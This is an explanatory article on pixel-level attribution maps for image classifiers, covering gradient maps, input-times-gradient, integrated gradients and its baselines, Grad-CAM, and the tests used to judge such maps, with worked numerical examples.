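# Integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and Grad-CAM for image models, and why pixel-level maps are noisy at edges

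## What is a pixel-level explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "coffee cup". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. A mid-sized network has tens of millions of weights, and reading them does not explain why a particular photograph was classified as a goldfinch. An attribution map is one attempt to explain such a result. It is an array the size of the image that gives each pixel or patch a score for how much it mattered to one output of the network.

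The common methods for computing these maps give results that look very different. The gradient map, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients start from the effect of single pixels on the output, and their maps are grainy, with ragged edges. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network and gives smooth, coarse blobs. Relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the network layer by layer, and some versions are specific to transformers. Whether the grain is a defect depends on what the scores measure and how they were turned into a picture.

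### Images, logits and derivatives

The network takes in a colour image as an array of numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard input size, has 50,176 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network uses these numbers to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to one and serve as probabilities.

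Attribution methods usually explain the logit rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) preferred the logit for generating images that maximise a class's score, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

Suppose the goldfinch logit is 12.000, and adding 0.01 to the green value of one pixel raises it to 12.003. The change per unit is 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3. The derivative is the value this ratio approaches as the step shrinks towards zero. Its sign shows whether the logit rises or falls as the green value increases, and its size shows how fast.

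Simonyan and colleagues also described the derivatives as the weights of a linear model that approximates the network near a given image x₀. In this model, the logit is approximately w·x + b, where w collects the 150,528 derivatives and b is a constant. The approximation holds only near x₀, and a different photograph has a different w, whereas a truly linear classifier would have the same w for every image. Estimating the derivatives by nudging each input number in turn would take 150,528 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them all in one forward and one backward pass, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

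### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new array, called the feature map, whose values are large where the filter's pattern occurs. For example, a filter with weights −1 and +1 turns a row of brightness values 10, 10, 200, 200 into 0, 190, 0, which is zero where the brightness is constant and large at the edge. Most layers then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

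Feature maps shrink on the way through the network. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time, which halves the map's width and height. Pooling also shrinks a map by replacing each small window of values with their maximum (max pooling) or their average.

ResNet-50 is the convolutional network that appears most often in work on attribution. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced its family of networks, in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses ResNet-50, lists its feature-map sizes as 224 pixels across at the input, then 112, 56, 28 and 14. One more halving gives a 7 × 7 grid, while the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 2,048. The final maps therefore hold a rich description of what is in the image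 but can place it at only 49 positions. The network averages each of these maps to a single number, and a linear layer turns those numbers into logits.

A vision transformer (ViT) keeps one grid throughout. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3). A learned linear map turns these into a vector, or token, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, which starts out the same for every image. The final state of the class token alone determines the logits, so the patches can affect them only by passing information to that token through the layers in between. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through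 attention* (2020) notes that the labels also act on the model only through this token during training.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and applies a softmax to get weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new content is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately.

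Layer normalisation precedes each of these two steps. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Changing one entry therefore changes all the others in that token.

The two designs also mix information over different distances. A filter in an early convolutional layer covers a few neighbouring pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of a ViT attend to much of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches.

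### Sensitivity and contribution

People use attribution maps to answer two questions that are easy to confuse: which changes to the image would change the classifier's score (sensitivity), and how much each part of the image contributed to the current score (contribution).

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, used an investment example to distinguish a model's sensitivity to an input from that input's contribution to the output. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. If someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, with $105,000 coming from the first and $10,000 from the second. The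 second investment ranks higher by sensitivity and the first ranks higher by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

Sensitivities and contributions even have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. A sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, while a contribution is an amount of output. The paper gives the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) when both inputs are zero. The output is 1, and all of it comes from the cosine term. But the derivative is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so a sensitivity map would mark only X₁, whose term adds nothing to the output.

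*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can highlight the flowers, even though they are not evidence for a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the score. The derivatives are correct, but someone who reads the map as a list of evidence will think that the network has made a mistake or that the map is noise.

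An input's contribution is always measured relative to a reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Relative to (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the natural division is to give each input half the credit. Relative to (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, so it gets all the credit. For an image, the reference point is called the baseline and is often a black image.

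*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that one map cannot, in general, both give the model's sensitivity to each input and account for its whole output. A linear model with D inputs has D weights, which are its sensitivities, and a constant. A map with D scores cannot hold all D + 1 numbers, so it can either record the weights and omit the constant, or account for the whole output without preserving the exact weights.

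A gradient map measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients estimate each pixel's contribution to the output by multiplying derivatives by pixel values or by the change from a baseline. Relevance propagation also estimates contributions. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing sensitivity methods and contribution methods separately, but many benchmarks do not follow this advice.

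### From scores to a picture

The gradient methods give a score to every colour value, so each pixel has three, and somebody has to merge them before there is anything to look at. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude of the three. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives a formula that adds up the magnitudes. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on integrated gradients, adds the signed scores first and takes the magnitude of the sum. The choice matters more than it might seem. Here are two invented pixels:

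| Rule | Pixel P (+3, −3, +0.5) | Pixel Q (+2, +2, +2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest magnitude | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of magnitudes | 6.5 | 6 |
| Magnitude of the sum | 0.5 | 6 |

If pixels P and Q are neighbours, adding the magnitudes of each pixel's scores gives them almost the same shade, while adding the signed scores leaves a dark speck next to a bright one. Both pictures come from the same network and the same derivatives.

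A map can show signed scores, usually with positive ones in red and negative ones in blue, or only their magnitudes. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that magnitudes gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. It suggests this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have derivatives of opposite sign, though both are balls. Ancona and colleagues object that magnitudes make evidence for the class indistinguishable from evidence against it.

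Taking the absolute value of each score also hides much of the noise. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel's effect was positive or negative on Inception V3, a large convolutional network, and they linked the high-frequency noise in the maps to this. Two adjacent scores of +5 and −5 appear as a red dot beside a blue one in a signed map, but as an even patch in an unsigned map. Shrinking the image then averages the signed scores to 0 and the unsigned ones to 5.

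The scores are then scaled to brightness values. A few pixels often score far above the rest, and if the highest score sets the top of the scale, everything else looks dark. The article on baselines therefore caps scores at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 map. If the top score is 100 and a typical pixel on the bird scores 4, then without a cap the bird appears at 4% of full brightness, and the map looks like a few bright dots on black. With a cap at 10, the bird appears at 40%, but so does every stray background pixel with a score of 4, so capping can make the shape visible and also make the map look noisier.

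A coarse map has to be enlarged to cover the image. When a 7 × 7 map is stretched over a 224 × 224 image, each score covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the usual interpolation creates a gradual slope between neighboring scores. That slope comes from the enlargement, not from the network. A map with 49 scores cannot show variation from pixel to pixel, whether or not such variation exists. Its smoothness can be compared fairly with the graininess of a 50,176-score map only after the finer map is averaged down to the same grid.

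### How researchers test a map

A map's appearance is a weak guide to how well it reflects the network. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their own expectations, which may not be the most faithful ones. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem with images of handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer. A network trained on these images exceeded 99% accuracy, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A variant of integrated gradients marked the corner, while an edge detector followed by blurring, which doesn't use the network, outlined the digits and looked like a sensible explanation.

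Researchers measure a map's faithfulness, which is how well its scores predict what happens to the classifier's output when pixels are removed or changed. The common test is the deletion curve. The tester removes pixels in order, highest score first, and plots the logit or probability as it falls. A steeper fall indicates a more faithful map. Samek and colleagues replaced 9 × 9 patches with random values and averaged the curves over 5,040 images. The output fell faster when relevance propagation chose the patches than when the gradient map did. This is roughly what one would expect, since replacing a patch comes closer to testing its contribution to the output than the output's sensitivity to it. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and a faster rise is better.

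Other tests measure whether the map falls on the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside the object's bounding box. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports a hit rate of 0.61 for a random point on its images, so a score of 0.65 is barely better than chance. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's total score that lies on the object. In the same paper's version, which follows the object's exact outline, a random map gets 0.18. For the grid pointing game, researchers tile images of different classes into a grid, compute the map for one class, and measure the share of positive score that lands in that class's tile. With nine tiles, a random map would score one ninth on average.

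Max-sensitivity measures how stable a map is. The tester makes several slightly altered copies of an image, recomputes the map for each, and records the largest change. A lower value means a more stable map. Nishankar and colleagues used three copies per image. Max-sensitivity is about changes in the map, unlike sensitivity in the earlier sense, which concerns the logit.

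## How are gradient maps, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients computed?

The gradient map, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients all start from the derivative of the class logit with respect to each number in the image. They differ in which image they take this derivative at and what they multiply it by. In the formulas below, F is the function that computes the logit from an image, x is the image as a list of numbers, and xᵢ is one of those numbers, such as the green value of one pixel.

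### The gradient map

The gradient map uses the derivative at the image itself and multiplies it by nothing:

scoreᵢ = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient maps for deep convolutional networks in 2013, treating the derivatives as the weights of a local linear model. They expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, but the definition of a derivative doesn't guarantee this.

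A toy network with two neighbouring pixels as input, of brightness x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, shows how the backward pass works. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 0.4 and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 0, and the logit is 3 times the first output plus 2 times the second, or 1.2. The backward pass starts at the logit with the derivatives of the logit with respect to these outputs, 3 and 2. A ReLU passes a derivative back unchanged if its input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, which leaves the 3 as it is and turns the 2 into zero. The backward pass then multiplies the 3 by the weights of x₁ and x₂ in x₁ − x₂, which are +1 and −1, so the gradient map is +3 for the first pixel and −3 for the second.

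The backward pass carries derivatives back through the network one layer at a time. A max-pooling layer sends the whole derivative to the position that held the maximum and zero to the other positions in the window. A convolutional layer applies a flipped copy of its filter to the derivatives it receives.

The maps were good enough for Simonyan and colleagues to locate objects with them. They took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's, and a colour-segmentation algorithm classified the remaining pixels. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but unlike their method, it was trained with marked object locations. Each of their published maps is an average over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, so it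 is probably less grainy than a single gradient map.

### Input-times-gradient

Input-times-gradient multiplies each derivative by the input number itself:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just a Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved the maps. They based this on example pictures from a network trained on 64 × 64 images and did not measure the improvement. Some of it may come from the photograph's own sharpness, since the gradient is now multiplied by the photograph.

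The product estimates how much the logit would fall if we set xᵢ to zero. If the derivative is 0.3 and the pixel's value is 0.8, setting the pixel to zero should lower the logit by about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The estimate is exact if the derivative stays at 0.3 as the pixel's value falls to zero. In the toy network, the scores are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. They add up to the logit, 1.2, though this does not hold for every network.

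The colour that zero represents depends on how the software prepares the image. Many networks, including Simonyan and colleagues', receive images after the average colour of the training set has been subtracted. If the average brightness is 0.45, a black pixel enters the network as −0.45 and can get a large score, while a mid-grey pixel enters as 0 and always gets a score of zero. The "zero baseline" in a paper can therefore be a black image or a grey one.

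The main weakness of input-times-gradient is that it uses the slope at the image to estimate how the output changes over the whole distance to zero. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two particular patterns. In the sequence they show, input-times-gradient missed one of the patterns entirely, although the network had classified the sequence correctly and needed both patterns to do so.

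### Saturation, and the average along a path

The weakness is easiest to see in a network with one input and one ReLU, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used to motivate integrated gradients:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1. Beyond that, f saturates, staying at 1 with a slope of 0. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. Going from the baseline to the input raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only input, so x should get all the credit. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so input-times-gradient is 2 × 0 = 0.

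Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Four equal steps from 0 to 2 have midpoints at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the true change in the output.

For an image x and a baseline image x′, the formula is

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

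The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, α = 0.25 gives the photograph at a quarter of its brightness. The integral is the average derivative over all these images, and the factor in front is the pixel's total change. All pixels brighten together, so the derivative for one pixel also depends on the brightness of the others. Replacing one pixel at a time instead measures each pixel's effect with the rest of the photograph intact. Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods on a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels ranked highest by single-pixel replacement lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

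Large networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, as a photograph brightens from black. The output for the correct class rises at small values of α and then hardly changes, so most of the integral comes from very dim copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey point out that this part of the path can lie outside the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients.

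Explaining a probability makes saturation worse, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a network adds two inputs and squeezes the sum into the range 0 to 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, and a sum of 100 becomes practically 1. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, though each still adds 100 to the sum. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the sum instead, which is the logit in an image classifier.

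### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients by writing down axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have, and then looking for a method that has them. They did not rely on tests such as deletion curves to justify the method because, they argued, when a map looks wrong or scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the network, the altered images or the attribution method.

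The axiom of sensitivity requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single input number and give different outputs, that number gets a non-zero score. "Sensitivity" here refers to the number's contribution to the output, not to a derivative. The gradient map and input-times-gradient both violate the axiom in the saturation example.

The axiom of implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every possible input to get the same scores, however differently they are built. Derivatives meet this requirement automatically, because they depend only on how the output changes with the input. DeepLIFT, the remedy for zero gradients described by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, does not. It compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference input, and so replaces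 derivatives with ratios of differences. Sundararajan and colleagues give these two networks as a counterexample:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always produce equal outputs. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. In practice, the two methods often give similar scores. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between them, except in networks that multiply inputs together.

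Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. It implies the axiom of sensitivity: if only one input number has changed, that number must get the whole difference. To see why integrated gradients has this property, call the output along the path g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). A tiny step dα changes each input number by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα. The output changes by each of these amounts times the matching derivative, all added up, so the chain rule gives

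g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the integrated-gradients scores. The argument requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of networks made of ReLUs and pooling layers.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the 150,528 scores, so spreading the difference evenly over every pixel would also satisfy it but explain nothing. It also holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, not only a straight one. Different paths divide the same total differently among the pixels, and some later methods choose other paths to reduce noise.

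Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path on grounds of symmetry. They argued that only this path guarantees equal scores for two inputs that play interchangeable roles in the network and have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Economists had already used the same formula to divide the cost of a project among its users. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) cite counterexamples to the 2017 claims of uniqueness and give four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

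The axioms still leave a choice between methods. For example, min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders. Neither input can raise the minimum until the other is on, so each gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

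### When input-times-gradient and integrated gradients agree

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so it adds up derivatives at m points along the path:

scoreᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With a single step (m = 1), the only point is the image itself. If the baseline is also zero, the formula becomes xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ, which is input-times-gradient.

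For some networks, integrated gradients needs only one step. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that it agrees exactly with input-times-gradient for ReLU networks without biases (the constants that layers add to their sums). In such a network, halving the brightness of the image halves every value in every layer. No value changes sign, so no ReLU switches on or off. The derivatives are therefore the same all along the path from zero to the image, and their average equals the derivative at the image. This is why the scores in the toy network added up to the logit.

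Adding a bias makes input-times-gradient and integrated gradients disagree. If the toy network's first filter becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3), the logit is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The derivatives at the image are still 3 and −3, so input-times-gradient still gives 1.8 and −0.6, which add up to four times the logit. As the image brightens from black, the ReLU switches on only at α = 0.75, so the derivatives are zero for the first three quarters of the path. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0.45 and −0.15, which add up to the logit, 0.3.

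Input-times-gradient is complete for ReLU networks without biases, which are not linear, so Sarpong and Commey's statement that it is complete only for linear functions is too narrow. Hesse and colleagues' proof also covers functions that grow as a higher power of the input's scale, such as the product x₁x₂, which quadruples when both inputs double. For this product, input-times-gradient is exactly twice integrated gradients.

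Most networks have biases, and these biases have a large effect. Hesse and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet with and without biases and measured the average relative difference between the two methods' scores. They also recorded top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class was among the network's five top-ranked classes.

| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
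| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small differences in the third column come from approximating the integral numerically. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly, but it requires training a new network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing one.

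### Choosing the baseline

If a pixel has the same colour in the image and in the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, and so is the pixel's score, however the network uses that pixel. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always score zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the black parts of the animal stay dark on the map. Nearly black pixels also score low: a pixel of brightness 0.02 gets one fiftieth of the score of a white pixel with the same average derivative.

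This follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent missing evidence, and missing evidence should get no credit. But black is often evidence. The Distill article gives the analogy of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but it would get a score of zero if the baseline were also zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or an image of random noise. If the baseline's output is near zero, the scores add up to roughly the photograph's output. If the logit is instead 12 for the photograph and 3 for the baseline, the scores add up to 9, and the remaining 3 is not assigned to any pixel. A near-zero output is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With that image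 as the baseline, the map would contain traces of the microscope.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the first condition because some outputs of an object detector are box coordinates, which are not near zero for a black image. It concludes that any image can serve as the baseline, as long as the user reads the scores as relative to it. This is mathematically sound, since completeness holds for every baseline, but it leaves the user to decide which comparison is worth making.

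The Distill article compares several alternatives to a black image, each with its own drawback:

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single colour | Fill the image with one colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move each colour value as far as the valid range allows | Contains much information about the original image |
| Blur | Blur the image heavily | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
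| Uniform noise | Draw every value at random | Pixels that happen to match the noise score near zero |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image | Pixels that the noise barely changes score near zero |
| Training images | Average the maps over many training photographs | Needs more samples to converge |

Averaging over several random baselines reduces the problem of chance matches. The version with training photographs is known as expected gradients.

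The article tested these baselines on 1,000 images that Inception V4 classified correctly. In a deletion test, which replaced pixels with an average value or blurred them, training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred pixels, which suggests that baselines score better when they resemble the test's way of removing pixels. In another test, which removed a box around the map's centre of mass, all baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. The article does not name a best baseline.

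Later measurements also show that the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. It measured the results with DiffID, the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better. Changing only the baseline almost doubled the score, from 0.156 with a zero baseline to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The average colour scored 0.272.

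*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) compared zero and random-noise baselines on 1,000 images. The test replaced regions with random values and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. On DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, the area was 23.63 with the zero baseline and 21.51 with one noise image. As in the Distill tests, the replacement resembles the better-scoring baseline, so the advantage may be partly an artefact. Using one noise image also made the map noisier, with a roughness of 1.62 against 1.52 for the zero baseline, but averaging over five noise images brought it back to 1.52. Goh and colleagues add that both a black image and pure noise are unlike anything in the training data.

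According to *FRInGe* (2026), researchers have since tried to reduce the dependence on a single baseline by averaging over many baselines, building sets of them, or weighting the candidates. Black baselines are still common. For example, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision models through concepts, uses a uniformly black image.

### Cost and the number of steps

Integrated gradients requires a forward and a backward pass for every step, while gradient maps and input-times-gradient require only one of each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which is more non-linear. The Distill article used 500. The steps are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once.

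The extra passes in integrated gradients can produce a better ranking of image parts. Hesse and colleagues blurred the lowest-scoring parts of images first and measured how high AlexNet's logit for the correct class stayed, so higher is better. Integrated gradients with 128 steps scored 7.57, the gradient map 3.62, and a random ranking 3.68. Like the deletion curve, this test favours methods that measure contributions. The gradient map clearly beat the random ranking on two of the study's four tests and was slightly worse on the other two.

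Completeness means the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if their sum differs noticeably from this, more steps are needed. In the saturation example, four steps use the slopes at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, because the usual formula takes the slope at the end of each step, not in the middle. Software normally treats the slope at the kink, x = 1, as zero, so the average slope is 0.25 and the score is 0.5, half the true change. The score rises to 0.9 with twenty steps, 0.95 with forty and 0.98 with a hundred.

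However, this check can miss errors in individual pixel scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error equals the numerical error of the summed integral, so it measures the error in the total exactly. If one pixel's score is 5 too high and its neighbour's is 5 too low, the total is still right.

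*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the change in output among 16,384 routes through the network instead of among pixels. On 1,012 images with a black baseline, the completeness error was already below 1% of the change in output with only 8 steps, but the list of the most important routes took longer to settle. At 64 steps, it overlapped by more than 90% with the list from 512 steps on the vast majority of images. If pixel scores behave similarly, a map can pass the completeness check while some of its grain still comes from using too few steps. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the grain changes would test this.

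## How does Grad-CAM work, and why are its maps smooth but coarse?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) also uses derivatives of a class's logit, but takes them with respect to the feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels, so the backward pass stops at that layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) from class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method for networks that average each final feature map to a single number and feed the averages to one linear layer. Grad-CAM works for most convolutional networks and requires no retraining.

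### Computing the map

The user first chooses a layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional one. Late convolutional layers respond to meaningful patterns such as object parts and still keep spatial information, which is lost in the fully connected layers that follow in some networks.

A forward pass gives the layer's feature maps, A¹ to Aᴷ, and a short backward pass gives the derivative of the logit y with respect to every value in them. The weight of each feature map is its average derivative over all Z positions:

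αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The coarse map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values replaced by zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges L to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, [[1, 0], [2, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, 3]], with weights of 0.5 and −0.25:

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
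| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |

The result is [[0.5, 0], [1, 0]]. The ReLU has set the right-hand column to zero, where the feature with a negative weight was active. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. When they left out the ReLU, the error rate in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The ReLU also prevents the map from showing evidence against the class.

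### Why the map is not grainy

In ResNet-50, only average pooling and one linear layer come after the last feature maps. The backward pass therefore stops before it reaches the convolutions and ReLUs of the earlier layers, so they cannot add irregularity to the derivatives used in the map.

Using an earlier layer recovers some of the lost spatial detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively worse at shallower layers of VGG16 and AlexNet. *Relevance-CAM* reports that gradient-based CAM methods give noisy maps at intermediate layers and attributes this to shattered gradients, which are derivatives that change erratically from one position to the next.

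The layer at which an attribution method is applied may matter more than the method's formula. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found that performance differences between some methods essentially vanish when the methods use the same layer. Differences between Grad-CAM at the last layer and integrated gradients at the pixels are therefore partly due to the layers.

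Averaging the derivatives over space also removes irregularity. Each of VGG16's last feature maps has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. If the 196 derivatives of one map varied independently around a common value, their average would vary only one fourteenth as much. Even if they didn't vary independently, differences between the derivatives at neighbouring positions could not appear in the result, because each feature map gets a single weight.

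Interpolation then smooths over the steps between the remaining scores.

### Blur and misplacement at object boundaries

Each cell of ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose one cell scores 1 and the next scores 0. Their centres are 32 pixels apart, so the enlarged map falls by about 0.03 per pixel, and a sharp outline becomes a ramp 32 pixels wide. The middle of the ramp lies on the border between the two cells, even if the object ends ten pixels to one side of it. Earlier convolutions combine values from neighbouring positions, so a cell's score also depends on pixels outside its own 32 × 32 area, and a high score can appear beside the object that caused it.

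A gradient map has the opposite fault. It has a separate score for each side of an outline, but neighbouring pixels get very different scores.

The coarse grid affects small objects most. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that, after bilinear enlargement, the highest point of the map always lies at the centre of a cell. An object narrower than a cell can fall between two centres, and then no choice of weights can put the peak on it. They estimate that an object needs to cover about two cells in each direction, or four in all, and they measured a threshold of between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. On a 7 × 7 grid, four cells are 64 × 64 pixels, or 8% of the image. Adding a map from a layer with a finer grid raised the hit rate in the pointing game by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

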